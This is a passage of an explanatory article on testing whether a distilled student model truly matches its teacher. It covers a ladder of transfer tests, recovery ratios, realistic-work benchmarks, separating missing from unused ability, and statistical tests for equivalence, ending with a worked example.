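| Step | What changes | Likely causes if the trained student falls behind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fresh problems of the same kind | Contamination, or picking the luckiest of many students |
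| 2 | Wording, names and order of information | Reliance on familiar phrasing |
| 3 | Format, such as a spreadsheet instead of a written question | Habits tied to the training format |
| 4 | Subject, with the necessary facts supplied | Learning confined to the training subject |
| 5 | Length, by linking several tasks together | Errors that build up, or failure to notice them |
| 6 | Realistic work, graded blind by experts | Missing knowledge, vague requests, qualities no program checked |

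The fresh problems should be private, newer than the training data and as hard as the old ones, like the problems that people wrote to match GSM8K. Rewording the problems then checks whether the student's answers depend on phrasing. Bean and colleagues note that small changes in a prompt can affect a language model's answer, and that a human exam is unlikely to repeat a question in several phrasings. Changing the numbers is risky because arbitrary replacements can make a problem test arithmetic as well. AIME problems, for example, use numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable because people sit the competition without a calculator.

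Changing the format can cause grading errors as well as worse answers from the model. Lambert cites a finding that a formatting mismatch can reduce a score from 60% to nearly zero. Someone should therefore read some of the failures at step 3 before drawing conclusions from them.

For step 5, the safest way to lengthen a task is to join pieces that the models have already attempted separately, because the developer can then predict the result. If a teacher gets 95% of single pieces right and a student 92%, and errors are independent, the teacher should complete six linked pieces 74% of the time and the student 61%. A student that scores about 61% has the same small weakness on each piece as before, compounded over six pieces. If it scores 45%, something else is going wrong. Perhaps it doesn't notice its own mistakes.

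Picking tasks that take people longer is not a reliable substitute. On the freelance projects that the Center for AI Safety used, models' success rates were no lower on projects that took professionals longer. The models could not do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but finished some hours-long coding jobs in minutes.

The developer computes the recovery ratio at every step. Harder tasks can lower it even if nothing else changes, so it is worth also computing a version based on log-odds. With L = ln(score / (1 − score)),

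log-odds recovery = (L after training − L before) / (L teacher − L before)

In the earlier example of saturated tests, the ordinary ratio fell from 88% to 36% as the problems got harder, but the log-odds version would be 67% at every difficulty. The log-odds version becomes unstable when any score is near 0% or 100%, and it is only approximate when a test mixes easy and hard problems.

A sudden fall between two steps suggests that whatever changed between them is the cause. If the ratio drops from 95% to 50% on fresh problems, the published score was probably misleading, and it makes sense to check the training data before looking for subtler causes. A sudden fall at step 3 is more encouraging, because a new format shouldn't require new ability and the student may need only a better prompt. Several things change at once at step 6, so the developer has to divide it further, for instance by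 adding full instructions or a sheet of specialised facts to half of the tasks.

If the ratio falls gradually, that suggests the student learned the capability only for tasks like its training examples. But if the ordinary ratio falls gradually while the log-odds ratio stays level, the tasks probably just got harder. If the ratio stays high all the way to realistic tasks, the student has most likely learned the teacher's capability.

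### Benchmarks of realistic work

Few developers can assemble hundreds of realistic tasks and expert graders, so many will borrow from existing benchmarks. Three of the main ones cover different kinds of computer-based work.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Average human time | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | 7 hours | Experts compare the result with a professional's |
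| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects, many in design, video and audio | 29 hours | Evaluators decide whether a client would accept the result |
| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law | 2 hours | A language model applies a rubric |

For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts to rank unlabelled pieces of work on the 220 public tasks. Each comparison took over an hour. They sampled each model three times per task and had three people grade each sample. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro scored highest, with work that experts judged at least as good as the professional's on 74% of tasks. OpenAI has not reported a GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, so the 74% figure is a poor guide to what current models can do.

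Brand and Burnham's main criticism of GDPval, in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026), is that its tasks are too self-contained and lack the irrelevant files and competing demands of an office. About 5% of the tasks also assume a date that has passed. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, along with the original brief and the freelancer's work. Three evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept each AI result, and the majority decides. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed rubrics for each project, but found that work could meet the criteria and still fall short of professional standards.

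The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects when the benchmark came out in October 2025. By mid-2026, scores had risen to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, partly because the testers gave the agents better tools, more time and a second agent to criticise drafts. The projects exclude work that involves talking to the client or working in a team.

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of their reliability than it sounds, because nearly all the work failed. Two people who each rejected 97.5% of the work at random would agree about 95% of the time. The evaluators may well be reliable, but showing this would require a sample with more acceptable work.

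APEX-Agents is closer to an office in that it gives the model a file system with many irrelevant documents, including unfinished projects for other clients. The top score was 30% in February 2026. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page has since listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5%, with a margin of 4.7 points. The tasks are now in version 1.1, so better models may not account for all of the rise.

A developer can also test a student on work its own staff do. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded models on jobs that Epoch AI's employees do regularly, such as designing a chart or planning an experiment. The test covered 11 tasks and six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric on average, yet Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back the result of every task. Hong (2026),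 in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that those newer models also fell short of the standard for employees. Eleven tasks from one organisation are too few to support general conclusions, but the results show why a developer should decide in advance whether a student has to satisfy most of a rubric or produce work that someone would accept.

None of these benchmarks was built to compare a student with its teacher, and a small student might complete no projects at all on the Remote Labor Index. A direct comparison is more informative in that case. Graders see the student's work and the teacher's side by side, unlabelled and in random order, and choose the one closer to being acceptable. They may still recognise which model produced the work. Patwardhan and colleagues note that OpenAI's models often used em dashes and that Grok sometimes gave its own name. A student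 that has copied its teacher's style will be harder to tell apart from it, but a grader who likes that style may be too generous to both.

An automatic grader can save money, but on GDPval one agreed with experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement between experts. The Center for AI Safety got worse results on the freelance projects when it tuned an automatic judge on older models, for which people had accepted 3.3% of the work, and then applied it to two newer models.

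| | People's verdict | Automatic judge |
|---|---|---|
| Older models combined | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The automatic judge ranked the models almost correctly, but its verdicts would have greatly inflated a recovery ratio. If GPT-5.5 were a student of Opus 4.8 and had started at the older models' level, the ratio would be 59% from people's verdicts and 94% from the judge's. One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how such errors can arise. It used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed. A judge would have to open the 3D file to notice.

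### Telling an absent ability from a hidden one

When a student falls behind at some step, the developer has to find out whether it lacks the ability or has it and doesn't use it. The type of failure gives some clues. Mazeika and colleagues found that 17.6% of the AI results on their projects had corrupted or unusable files, and 45.6% were of poor quality. Poor work in a file that opens normally is more likely to reflect what the model can do than a corrupted file, which might contain a good design.

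The easiest test is to improve the prompt. Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5 often lost on GDPval because of obvious formatting errors, so they wrote a general prompt telling it to check its work and view the finished pages as images. The prompt eliminated the black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDF files and reduced the share of slide files with serious formatting errors from 86% to 64%. Experts preferred GPT-5's work 5 percentage points more often. GPT-5 could evidently inspect its pages before the change, but it did so in only 15% of attempts, compared with 97% afterwards.

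The evaluator has to give the same prompt to the teacher and the original student. If a prompt raises the student's score from 32 to 40 and the teacher's from 60 to 68, it has drawn out existing ability in both models but explains none of the 28-point gap between them.

Sampling many attempts at each task, as pass@k does, can reveal an ability that rarely appears. Bean and colleagues mention an evaluation by Phuong and colleagues in which the models could succeed at the tasks but were unlikely to, because the highest scores came from responses they rarely gave. On realistic work, experts have to grade every attempt, so it usually makes more sense to run this test on the linked tasks of step 5, where a program can do the grading and lucky guesses are rare.

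The most informative test is to train the student briefly on text unrelated to the task and see whether its score rises. Training on everyday chat answers, for example, restored maths scores in students that had taken on another model's style. The original student should get the same training for a fair comparison, since its score might rise too.

A student's recovered score may reflect memory rather than ability. Lambert points to experiments in which reinforcement learning improved Qwen models' benchmark scores even though the rewards were random. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the gains must have come from something already in the models. Lambert attributes them to the base models having seen the test problems. Random rewards might also raise scores by strengthening a useful habit, such as writing out more steps. Either way, the developer should check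 whether scores also recover on new problems, which the student can't have memorized.

Training on the task itself is much weaker evidence. Suppose a student scores 30% on spreadsheet problems, trains on 5,000 solved ones and then scores 70%. The training may have taught it the ability or only brought out an ability it already had, and we can't tell which from the score. With 20 examples, new learning is less plausible, although 20 examples can still teach a simple format.

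A better test is to compare how quickly the student learns with and without distillation. The developer can train the distilled student and the student from before distillation on the same spreadsheet problems, then count how many examples each needs to reach 70%. If the distilled student needs 50 and the original needs 3,000, distillation taught the student something useful, even if it was not yet a working ability. If both need 3,000, the test gives no evidence that distillation helped.

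If a student fails all of these tests, users won't get the ability without more work, so it is missing for their purposes. The failure doesn't prove that the ability is absent, because someone may later find a better prompt.

### When two scores count as a match

Suppose a teacher completes 60% of 200 tasks, and its student completes 52% of another 200. The difference is 8 points. Its standard error, the typical size of the variation due to chance, is

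√(0.60 × 0.40 / 200 + 0.52 × 0.48 / 200) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 points

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from −2 to 18 points. It includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant, but it also includes a deficit of 17 points. A developer who reported from this result that the student performs as well as its teacher would be relying on weak evidence, because a test of this size would miss a true gap of 8 points more than 60% of the time. Detecting that gap four times out of five would take about 600 tasks for each model.

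Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard also gives no confidence intervals for its scores of 8.33% for Opus 4.8 and 6.25% for GPT-5.5. These scores correspond to 20 and 15 completed projects out of 240, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

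A cheap improvement is to give both models the same tasks and compare them task by task. Suppose 200 shared tasks turn out like this:

| | Student succeeds | Student fails |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher succeeds | 94 | 26 |
| Teacher fails | 10 | 70 |

The scores are still 60% and 52%, but only the 36 tasks on which the models differ say anything about which is better. If b tasks go to the teacher alone, c to the student alone, and there are n in total, the standard error of the difference is

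√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

which here is 2.9 points instead of 4.9. The 95% interval now runs from 2 to 14 points, so the student is worse. Pairing helps because both models find many of the same tasks easy or hard. If they had succeeded on largely unrelated tasks, with 56 going to the teacher alone and 40 to the student alone, the standard error would be 4.9 points again.

Showing that two models match requires a different test. Before running it, the developer chooses an equivalence margin, the largest gap that would make no practical difference. With a margin of 5 points, the developer can claim a match only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies between −5 and 5. The usual choice is a 90% interval, which is equivalent to testing each end of the margin at the 5% level. If the developer doesn't mind the student being better, it only needs to check that the student's deficit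 stays below 5 points.

The interval can also lie entirely beyond the margin, which shows a gap that matters, or straddle it, which leaves the result inconclusive. Narrow intervals require many tasks. If two models are equally good overall but their results differ on 18% of tasks, as in the table, the developer needs about 620 shared tasks to have an 80% chance of showing a match within 5 points. With separate tasks, the developer would need about 1,640 for each model. Few sets of realistic tasks are that large, so most claims that a student matches its teacher on realistic work will be premature, even if they are true. Widening the margin after seeing the scores would defeat its purpose.

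Repeating the same tasks doesn't solve this problem. Lambert's measurements for the Olmo 3 project found a standard deviation across three runs of 0.25 points on the MATH benchmark and 1.48 on GPQA. These figures cover only the randomness in a model's answers. A score of 60% on 200 tasks also has a standard error of about 3.5 points because another 200 tasks might have been easier or harder, and repeating the same tasks leaves most of that error in place. The developer should therefore average ten attempts at one task into a single result rather than count them as ten tasks. A model also tends to pass or fail tasks from the same project or folder together, so the standard error calculation should treat them as a group.

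The recovery ratio needs an interval too. A simple method is to draw a new set of tasks at random from the old set, allowing repeats, and recompute the ratio from all three models' results on it. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the ratios is an approximate interval. The ratio is not worth reporting if the interval is as wide as 20% to 110%.

### One student from start to verdict

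The hypothetical student from earlier rose from 40 to 78 on a maths benchmark, where its teacher scored 80, and from 20 to 32 on realistic tasks, where its teacher scored 60. Its developer wants to know whether the student has learned the teacher's skill at quantitative analysis, as defined above. The developer decides to count a gap of more than 5 points on a new format or subject as evidence that it has not, and to give the student no credit for writing like the teacher.

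All three models get the same calculator, harness and token budget. The developer uses 400 shared tasks at each of the first five steps. For the last step, it collects 200 jobs, such as forecasting a small company's cash from a folder of invoices, and specialists grade the results without knowing which model produced them. The scores are in percent.

| Step | Student before | Student after | Teacher | Recovery ratio | Log-odds ratio |
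|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published benchmark | 40 | 78 | 80 | 95% | 93% |
| Fresh problems | 40 | 74 | 80 | 85% | 81% |
| New wording | 39 | 73 | 79 | 85% | 81% |
| Spreadsheet format | 36 | 58 | 78 | 52% | 49% |
| New subjects | 34 | 54 | 76 | 48% | 45% |
| Linked tasks | 22 | 38 | 66 | 36% | 40% |
| Realistic work | 20 | 32 | 60 | 30% | 35% |

The published score was about four points too high. The developer found no copies of the test in its training data, but it had chosen this student from 20 candidates for its high score on that test, and luck would be expected to inflate a score chosen this way by about that much. On the fresh problems, the teacher solved 44 that the student missed, and the student solved 20 that the teacher missed. The teacher leads by 6 points, with a 90% interval from 2.7 to 9.3. The student is therefore somewhat worse than its teacher even at short maths problems,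 though the gap might be small enough not to matter.

New wording makes no difference. The spreadsheet format causes the only sudden fall, but it barely affects the teacher's performance, so the format isn't much harder in itself. After that, the ordinary ratio drops by another 22 points but the log-odds ratio by only 14, which suggests that some of the later decline comes from harder tasks.

The developer suspects a hidden ability, because a new format shouldn't need new mathematics. It uses separate practice tasks to write a one-page prompt on working with spreadsheets, then gives the prompt to all three models. The original student rises from 36 to 38, the trained student from 58 to 68 and the teacher from 78 to 79, which brings the ratio to 73%. The developer then gives both students a little SFT on 500 everyday chat answers that the original student wrote. With the prompt and this training,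 the trained student's score on realistic work rises from 32 to 41, while the teacher's rises from 60 to 61 with the prompt alone. The gap shrinks from 28 points to 20, so roughly 8 points reflected ability that the student had but wasn't using.

Next, the developer adds a sheet of the specialised facts each job requires, such as the relevant tax rules. The student then scores 49 and the teacher 63, so missing knowledge accounts for about 6 more points of the gap, and 14 remain. Each of these shares has an error of several points and would have been somewhat different if the developer had supplied the facts first.

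With the prompt and the facts, the teacher completed 42 of the 200 jobs that the student did not, and the student completed 14 that the teacher did not. The remaining gap is 14 points, with a 90% interval of 8 to 20 points, entirely beyond the margin. According to the specialists' comments, the student made a mistake partway through 27 of the 42 jobs and built on it. The student can often do the whole task, but not reliably. On the linked tasks, where a program can check the answers, it succeeded on 38% of tasks in a single attempt and on 69% at least once in 16 attempts.

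The student has not acquired its teacher's capability in quantitative analysis. It comes close on short written problems, though the developer can't claim a match even there. On other tasks, users can recover some of the shortfall with the spreadsheet prompt and a source of specialised facts. Most of the rest comes from errors that the student fails to catch, so the next round of training should have the teacher score the student's own long attempts. The developer will need new tasks to find out whether that worked.
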